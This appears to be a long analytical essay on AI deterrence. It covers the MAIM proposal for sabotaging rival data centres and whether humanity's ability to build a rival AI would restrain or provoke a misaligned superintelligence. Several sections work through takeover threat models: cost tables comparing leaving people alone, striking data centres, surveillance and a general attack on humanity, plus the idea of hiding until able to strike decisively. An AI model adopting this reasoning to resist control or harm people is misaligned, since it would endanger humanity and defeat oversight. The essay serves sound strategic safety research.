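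In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive) proposed that states use the vulnerability of data centres to deter one another. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Their proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

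Their argument begins with a commitment problem. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Defending the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. If AI systems took over AI research completely, a process called intelligence recursion in the proposal, a country a few months ahead might suddenly leave the others far behind. It might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

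Other states would therefore want to stop such a project, and the authors think those states could, by anything from covertly spoiling a training run to bombing the data centre or its power supply. Each state would know that its rivals could do this, so none would try for dominance. To make the arrangement more stable, states would tell each other what they would not tolerate, try mild sabotage first, let others see into their data centres, and place those data centres far from cities.

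MAIM is named after MAD, the nuclear deterrence doctrine, but under MAIM a state threatens a preventive attack rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, five months before the United States decided to attack Iran again.

### Whether the threat would work

The dispute over MAIM depends partly on how much and how quickly AI would shift power, since Powell identified large, rapid shifts as the conditions for preventive war. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its use. A rival could respond to each step as it came. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even very advanced AI would be unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared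 rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its controls off any network. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI could therefore still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to start a war over the gap.

Even if both arguments are right, an attack could still happen. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, true or not, and companies looking for investors have reasons to exaggerate its power.

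Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM has no clear red line, because no event would show that a rival is about to build superintelligence as unmistakably as a nuclear attack shows itself. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full automation of AI research as the line. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits, since nobody has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. The grid is a weak comparison, because everyone would notice if it failed. Companies already use AI to assist their research, and a foreign government would have to judge from outside when assistance had become full automation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same difficulty. Another critic fears that recursion could take only days or weeks, which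 would leave no time to act, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would succeed. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, and on fragile supply chains. They have the better argument if the aim is to delay one project for a year, since that might require hitting only a few sites, but Mazarr is more convincing about the difficulty of keeping a large country from building advanced AI at all.

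Even likely sabotage may not deter a determined state. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and X what the state then loses compared with never having tried. Racing is worthwhile as long as

(1 − s) × V > s × X.

If V is 100 and s is 80%, racing is worthwhile unless X is more than 25. If s is 50%, X has to be more than 100. But if sabotage destroys only the project, the state loses little beyond the money it has spent, because it would have lost the project anyway by giving it up. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made this objection soon after the proposal appeared.

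Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop such a state. Sabotage by rivals would slow the state down, it would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Tan's model also gives some support to the threat of sabotage. In the model, a catastrophe that would hurt everyone does not restrain the racers, because each expects to suffer it whether or not it holds back. A penalty that only the racing state suffers can restrain it, and sabotage would be such a penalty.

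Two of their other replies are hard to reconcile. They answer critics who say that a state may not know who sabotaged it by arguing that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who is behind it. But they also want to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no obvious reason does not convey that warning, and the rival's engineers may just look for a fault in their software.

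A larger attack would send a clear message but be much more dangerous. Under the attack rule from the Iraq war, the attacker weighs the loss it hopes to avoid against the expected harm from retaliation. Both would be enormous here, so small changes in either estimate could tip a government towards war. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger and that MAIM would add rules to it. Some rivalry of this kind would probably develop without MAIM, but a government that has announced it will bomb data centres under certain conditions may find it harder to hold back when its evidence is poor.

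In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who favour cooperation over racing, think a regime like MAIM would probably be temporary, because states will need less hardware for the same result as chips and methods improve, and smaller projects are harder to find and hit. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM might hold for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

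### Exposure or dispersal

MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and they would treat a rival that insisted on doing so as hostile. The Gulf strikes make a rival's motives harder to judge. A government that puts its data centres underground may be preparing a bid for dominance, or it may only want to protect them from the kind of damage that a few Iranian drones did to Amazon's.

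Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. He also recommends dispersing, hiding, hardening and duplicating the equipment so that an attack would have little chance of success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient over trying to limit the pace of progress. Such protection is expensive, and the equipment's owners must pay for it before they know whether they will need it. Mueller adds that protecting only some parts may achieve little, since an attacker can choose the weakest. For example, putting a data centre underground is of limited use if its power lines run above ground and its replacement chips all come from Taiwan.

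Dispersal and hardening would also help people keep the means to build a rival if a misaligned AI turned against them, as tunnels helped Iran keep its uranium. But the same precautions would protect the misaligned AI if it was running in those data centres. It could copy its own files as easily as people could copy theirs, and people could not remove it by force from any site built to survive a missile.

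## Would the capacity to build a rival deter a misaligned AI or provoke it?

Writers on AI risk have mentioned people's capacity to build a rival AI, meaning enough chips, model files and engineers to do it, mainly as a reason to expect a misaligned AI to attack. Nobody has set out the opposite case, that this capacity would protect people, as fully as Fuhrmann has for nuclear latency, so most of that case has to be inferred from his theory and from work on bargaining.

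### Reasons to expect an attack

*The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people could threaten an artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by building a second ASI with a different set of goals". It adds that the first ASI would probably eliminate all its rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so. The passage does not claim that the ASI would accept a long or uncertain war to remove the threat.

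MIRI also expects people to die even if they threaten nobody. The AI would want the energy and materials people live on, and its fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. A promise not to build a rival would not help with either problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that an AI with the whole solar system to use would still not leave the Earth alone. In his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man could easily afford it, but he won't pay for something he doesn't want.

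In the same essay, Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and "build a new AI after". He was explaining why undemanding AIs would not be the last ones anybody built, but the remark also matters for deterrence because it implies that behaving well would not let an AI stop people from building a successor.

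Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares develop the wider argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that people are almost never the most efficient way to get anything an AI might want. This answers the claim that an AI would keep people as workers or advisers, but it does not show that the AI would bother to kill them. The AI would do that only if they were in its way or dangerous.

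### Reasons to expect a bargain

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and asks when it would still hold back. In his simplest case, the AI can buy zinc from people or steal it. It gains the most by stealing if nobody punishes it, but it gains more by trading than by stealing and being punished. The AI therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do if punishing it leaves them better off than accepting the loss.

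Thompson then considers cases in which people have less power. If they cannot punish the AI but can move to a competing AI's territory, each AI limits what it takes so as not to drive them away. If there is only one AI and people cannot escape it, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because ruining them would reduce what it can take later. If the AI has no long-term interest in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

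A small calculation, which is not Thompson's, shows what a latent rival would do to the case of the single patient AI. Suppose people produce 1 a year, the AI takes 0.4, and it values each year at 90% of the year before. The income is worth 4 to it. If seizing everything at once would bring 2, it spares them. Now suppose that each year people have a chance h of building a rival that ends this income. The income is then worth

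0.4 / [1 − 0.9(1 − h)].

This is 2.1 at h = 10%, where the AI still spares people, and 1.7 at 15%, where it seizes everything. A rival would also endanger whatever else the AI owned, so the true limit would probably be lower. In Thompson's model, a patient AI spares people because they provide income. Once they are also dangerous, a patient AI has more to lose by waiting, as a patient state does in Fearon's account of preventive war.

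Others argue that war is a poor way to get things. AI Impacts' *We don’t trade with ants* objects to the idea that the strong have no reason to negotiate when they can steal. It gives the example that ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, and people might well pay for that. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as people) points out that strong animals and groups usually cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them, and that attacks do the attacker more harm as victims learn to hit back. But many of its examples are animals such as bees and jellyfish, which could never build a competitor to humanity, so they don't address the danger at issue here. Its comparison with criminal gangs and large companies, which often prefer new markets to destroying each other, is closer.

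Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, has also argued that a misaligned AI would more likely negotiate than fight. He thinks rational parties go to war because they are uncertain about each other's strength, cannot rely on each other's promises, or want something that cannot be divided. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and an AI.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses the same kind of model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects uncertainty to be worse between AI and humanity than between states, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side may interpret evidence differently. He also expects sudden jumps in AI capability, after which the terms of any earlier deal would no longer suit the stronger side. And he thinks the two sides would lack focal points,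 the obvious shared limits that enemies sometimes respect without a formal agreement. States can spare each other's cities or stop at a river, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory.

Goldstein has the better of this argument, at least where people might be building a rival in secret. Secrecy creates the uncertainty, and the rival would be a sudden change in power. But a bargain can also be possible and still be a bad one. An AI that could win a war would pay no more for peace than the war would cost it. In the terms used for deterrence, where C is the harm a rival would do to it, p the chance of a rival if it attacks and q the chance if it doesn't, the most it would concede is

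K + (p − q) × C,

where K is what the war itself would cost it. Suppose K is 10 and C is 100. If an attack would raise the chance of a rival from 20% to 50%, people could ask for up to 40. If an attack would cut the chance from 60% to 50%, they could ask for nothing. The capacity to build a rival improves their terms only if attacking them makes a rival more likely.

Goldstein and MIRI disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind. Goldstein limits his analysis to systems with roughly human power, because a vastly stronger one would not need a strategy for dealing with people, just as people don't need one for dealing with an anthill. MIRI is mostly concerned with the vastly stronger kind. An AI that has gained great power but not yet won falls somewhere between the two, though it may not remain there.

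### Five premises

The capacity to build a rival would deter a misaligned AI only if five things were true. The argument as a whole is an inference from Fuhrmann's theory, though other writers have discussed parts of it.

| Premise | Published position | Nuclear case to compare |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a rival in time | MIRI says they could build one, but not how fast | Iraq, 1990–91 |
| A rival would harm the AI | MIRI says it would be a threat | China, 1964 |
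| People would build one if attacked | None; an inference | Iraq after 1981, Iran after June 2025 |
| They would not build one if the AI spared them | Yudkowsky implies they would | Japan, Iraq in 1981 |
| The AI cannot cheaply remove the capacity first | MIRI expects it to if it can do so easily | Yongbyon in 1994, Al Kibar in 2007 |

Iraq's crash programme of 1990 is a discouraging precedent for building under attack, since it was already months behind when coalition bombing stopped it. People building a rival would also have to work while the misaligned AI searched for them, and they would get no new chips if it controlled the factories. By the earlier estimate, a leading training run would take nearly five months with 100,000 chips. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as a nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people, which would give it about 4,000 years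 of thought in those five months. MIRI accepts that the superintelligence would be slowed down by experiments, but a rival would still almost certainly come too late to stop it. Five months might be soon enough if the misaligned AI had only roughly human power.

A rival would not necessarily harm a misaligned AI. American officials judged in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify an attack. An AI with most of the world's computing power might judge a small competitor the same way, in which case humanity's capacity to build one would neither deter nor provoke it.

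Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a reason for a misaligned AI to worry about a rival. He argues that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons it threatens people, even if the weaker one built it. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and creates a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI then dismantles its creator's hardware. Giving both the same goal may not help, because if each counts only the paper clips it makes itself, they compete for the same metal. People could therefore threaten a misaligned AI without first working out how to give a rival good goals. Even a modified copy of the misaligned AI might be enough.

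But Salib also argues that AIs may cooperate more easily than people do. He uses this to explain how AIs might jointly avoid improving themselves, but it is also a problem for deterrence, because a rival whose goals also conflicted with people's might divide the world with the first AI instead of fighting it. States that threaten to build nuclear weapons do not have this problem, because the weapons cannot make a deal with the enemy.

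The same danger makes it harder to believe that people would carry out the threat. MIRI compares superintelligence built with anything like present methods to a suicide bomb that kills its builder and everyone else. If people accept that, their threat to build a rival is believable only when they expect to die anyway. The threat might help to deter an AI from exterminating people but not from seizing a few power stations, just as nobody would believe Japan if it threatened to build a nuclear bomb over a brief intrusion into its airspace. The record of how states respond to strikes on their nuclear programmes is mixed too. Iraq greatly expanded its programme after Israel bombed Osirak, but eight months after the strikes of June 2025 Iran had not tested a nuclear weapon.

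The premise that people would hold back if the AI spared them is the weakest. Begin attacked Iraq because he expected it to build a bomb whatever Israel did, and an AI would have better grounds to expect people to build a rival whatever it did. Japan can run an enrichment plant for fifty years without coming any closer to a bomb than it wants to. But AI companies earn money by making their systems more capable, and MIRI notes that the leading ones openly aim to match people at everything, so ordinary commercial progress would look to the AI like progress towards a rival.

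Getting everyone to hold back at once would also be hard. Yudkowsky observes that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would continue. Suppose 50 groups could each build a rival, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year without provocation. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If an attack raised each group's chance to 5%, the total would rise to 92%. With 200 groups, the total is 98% without an attack and almost 100% with one, so attacking makes hardly any difference. Spreading the capacity more widely helps it survive an attack, but makes it harder for anyone to promise that it won't be used.

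Survivors who had just lost much of the world to an AI might be far more careful than today's companies. They might ban advanced AI outright, as MIRI already recommends. But the AI would have to believe that the ban would last and that nobody was breaking it.

Finally, the AI must be unable to remove the capacity without great effort or harm to itself. Syria lost the reactor at Al Kibar in one night and never rebuilt it, while North Korea's artillery made a strike on Yongbyon look too dangerous. People's chip factories are as exposed as the Al Kibar reactor was, but model files are nearly impossible to eliminate. Israel also had no use for Osirak, whereas a misaligned AI would need chips and might cripple its own growth by bombing the world's best chip factories. It would have more reason to seize the factories than to bomb them, and people might then threaten to destroy them first. That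 threat could deter an attack, as Pakistan's ability to bomb Indian reactors did, but it would not require a rival AI.

### What remains of the three mechanisms

Deterrence by delayed attack is the threat to build a weapon during a conflict and then use it. It can work only if the conflict lasts longer than it takes to build the weapon. Humans might deter an AI this way if it could not win within a year. The threat would fail against an AI that could find and destroy every large data centre in a week, because any rival AI strong enough to change the outcome of the war would have to run in a large data centre.

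Deterrence by doubt has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a long war. Model files and small groups of chips are easy to hide, so the AI could seldom be certain that people had nothing hidden. But a finished rival of similar strength would need a great deal of computing and power, which an AI watching the electricity grid would probably notice. The AI could therefore be fairly sure that no such rival existed yet, but it couldn't rule out that someone was working on one. That uncertainty gives it a reason to hurry, unlike doubt about a finished weapon, which may restrain an attacker, as it may have restrained India by 1987.

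Deterrence by proliferation is the most plausible kind, though only under narrow conditions. The threat is that attacking would give the AI a lasting competitor it would not otherwise have had. The delay before that rival is built matters less if the AI is patient. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm of 100 in five years counts as 95 today, compared with 62 at the 10% rate used earlier. The threat might therefore discourage limited aggression, such as taking over a region's power supply, if people could still build a rival elsewhere and the AI believed they would not do so unless it attacked. It does little to deter an attack that would leave nobody able to build one.

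### Hidden projects and worst-case reasoning

The attack rule from the Iraq war compares the losses an attacker would avoid by ending a programme with those it would suffer from the attack and from retaliation. It leaves out the possibility that an attack causes people to start a programme, which the invented figures below include. Each total adds what the AI would lose by taking a course of action, including through retaliation, to its expected loss from a rival. That expected loss is the chance that people still build a rival multiplied by L, the amount the AI would lose if they did.

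| Course of action | Cost | Chance of a rival | Total if L = 100 | Total if L = 1,000 | Total if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 20% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Strike known factories and data centres | 10 | 15% | 25 | 160 | 1,510 |
| Attack people in general | 150 | 2% | 152 | 170 | 350 |
| Watch people closely | 20 | 5% | 25 | 70 | 520 |

If L is 100, the AI does best to leave people alone. If L is 1,000 and the AI cannot watch people closely, it does best to strike the sites it knows about. That strike removes only a quarter of the danger, because some projects are hidden and the attack gives other people a reason to start their own. If L is 10,000, the AI does best to attack people in general, because it no longer matters where the projects are. Similarly, the United States in 2003 could end its worry about hidden Iraqi weapons only by removing the government.

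If people could convince the AI that a strike on known sites would raise the chance of a rival to 25%, that strike would be worse than doing nothing, however large L was. Deterrence by proliferation would have worked against it. But a general attack would still be better than doing nothing once L passed about 830. A threat strong enough to deter a limited strike can therefore leave a general attack as the only one worth making.

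When L is very large, the drawbacks of each action hardly matter, and the AI should choose whichever action leaves the smallest chance of a rival. Vice-President Cheney's rule about a 1% chance of a terrorist bomb followed the same logic. But worst-case reasoning does not always favour attack. If a war against everyone would leave a 25% chance of a rival, perhaps because desperate governments would pool all their resources, leaving people alone would be safer however large L is.

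The idea that hidden projects could lead an AI to attack people in general is an inference from the Iraq case, and MIRI's argument for expecting an attack does not rely on it. An AI that feared rival projects could also sabotage them without open war. In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable sees competing AI projects as a major threat and sabotages them, according to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*. Governments have sabotaged nuclear programmes without starting a war, as with the Stuxnet worm in Iran.

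### Dependence, failure and surveillance

An AI may depend on the same people who could build a rival. According to The Spectator's review of their book, even Yudkowsky and Soares expect a new superintelligence to need human help at first. People would have to repair power lines, mine copper and run chip factories until machines could do it. An AI that killed the engineers who maintain its data centres would remove a threat but also lose their support, whereas Israel never depended on Iraq's nuclear scientists.

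The AI's dependence on human labour is probably the best reason to expect restraint early on, but that labour would then be protecting people, rather than their capacity to build a rival. Similarly, Japan's alliance with the United States may explain its safety better than its enrichment plant does. The AI would also depend on people less as it acquired its own robots and factories. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects machines to replace people in almost every role, and people could not easily stop this without refusing to do the work that kept them safe.

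An attack could also fail and bring about the rival it was meant to prevent. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor and faced a larger Iraqi programme ten years later. Since people can copy model files and hide them anywhere, an AI planning a limited strike should expect some capacity to survive. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would avoid a fair fight by making itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. This is a good answer if the AI can safely wait, and it suggests that the risk of failure is more likely to delay an attack than prevent one.

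Whether waiting helps the AI depends on who is gaining strength faster. In Fearon's model, only the side that expects to become weaker has a preventive motive. If the AI adds data centres and robots every month while people struggle to keep old chips running, it has no reason to hurry. People would then have a reason to act early, by attacking the AI or building a rival while they still could. But an AI that expected this might strike first. Goldstein concentrates on the existing AI's growth, but a bargain would be even harder to reach if each side feared the other's next jump in strength.

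Close surveillance might break this circle. In the table, an AI whose surveillance cut the chance of a surprise to 5% would prefer watching people to striking known sites. It would also prefer watching to a general attack unless L was above about 4,300. Israel was under less pressure to act when inspectors visited Iran's plants and Iran needed a year to make bomb material than when Iran needed only days. An AI that controlled communications and the power grid could watch people far more thoroughly than the IAEA watched Iran.

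But surveillance that reassured the AI would also remove most of people's protection. If the AI knew about every project to build a rival, it could stop each one early, so the threat to build one after an attack would do much less to deter it. People might survive, but they would have little bargaining power left.

### Where the analogy fails

No latent state has faced its enemy entirely alone. The American alliance protected Japan, and fear of international condemnation helped restrain India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. In October 2024 President Biden persuaded Israel to choose targets other than Iran's nuclear sites. People facing a misaligned AI would have no stronger ally to protect them, and the AI would not have to consider the opinion of outside powers. Several competing AIs might offer similar protection, as in Thompson's case of people who can move between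 them, but if a competing AI already existed, people's capacity to build another would matter much less. Fuhrmann's more encouraging findings come largely from a world with alliances, and we can't know how far they would hold without alliances.

Humanity is also not a single actor, so nobody can decide for everyone whether to build a rival AI. In Iraq, India and Japan, a president or cabinet decided whether to build a bomb, and enemies could try to judge that government's intentions. With AI, one reckless laboratory could build a rival even if all the others held back. Some governments might even help the misaligned AI, and tell it about everyone else's projects, in return for better treatment. Goldstein notes that the misaligned AI might itself be a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents or a loose union of different ones. A loose union might be no better able to keep a promise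 than people are.

The AI's aims and patience are unknown too. Whitlark could compare American presidents by what they had said about nuclear weapons before taking office, but developers cannot yet confidently read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and a dangerous AI would have reasons to hide them. A patient AI would take a distant rival seriously, which makes both deterrence and preventive attack more likely, while a short-sighted one might ignore the threat. An AI might also value survival differently from a government, or only as a means to something else. Salib cautions that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here. The arguments require only that the system act as if it feared a rival.

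A state attacking a nuclear programme could also accept partial success. Israel delayed Iraq's programme and could have attacked again. An AI that eliminated humanity would never again have to worry about people building a rival, which makes an all-out attack more attractive to it than to any state that has considered striking a reactor.

### What restraint and inspection would mean

To show restraint, people would have to stop large training runs and let the AI confirm that they had stopped. To keep superintelligence from being built at all, MIRI proposes something similar for today's world, an "off switch" that would track hardware and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored, secure sites. After a partial loss of control, records from such a system could help reassure the misaligned AI that nobody was preparing a rival. But the AI could also use them to find exactly where to strike,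 and fear of being targeted this way is one reason Iran has refused to account for its enriched uranium.

Model files would be the hardest part to verify. Iraq destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and could not prove it afterwards. People who deleted every known copy of a model would face the same problem, because they could not show that nobody had kept another. Chips are easier to inspect, since nobody can copy them and the large clusters needed for a strong rival use a lot of power.

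People might therefore keep their chips in storage under seals that the AI could check. North Korea's spent fuel was kept in a similar way after 1994, inside the country and under inspection. Unlike Libya, which sent its equipment abroad, people would still have something to return to if the AI broke its side of the deal. But the AI would be reassured only if it could destroy the stored chips before people finished a rival. People would want the chips to survive such an attack, because otherwise they would not deter the AI. Japan avoids this problem mainly because it does not have to rely on its plutonium for protection.

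The AI would have to give assurances as well. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capability so that neither side has to fear a sudden change in power. He also suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions, which would create more of the shared limits he thinks are missing. People could adopt these measures while still in control. Later, the AI would have to accept a cap on its own growth, and people would need a way to punish it for breaking the agreement.

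People could threaten to punish a misaligned AI without building a rival. India and Pakistan have kept their promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites since 1988, and each could retaliate against the other's sites. People would have similar leverage over an AI if they could still destroy the power stations and chip factories it relied on. They could use this threat immediately, without the danger of creating another AI they could not control. They would lose this leverage once the AI could protect or replace those facilities.
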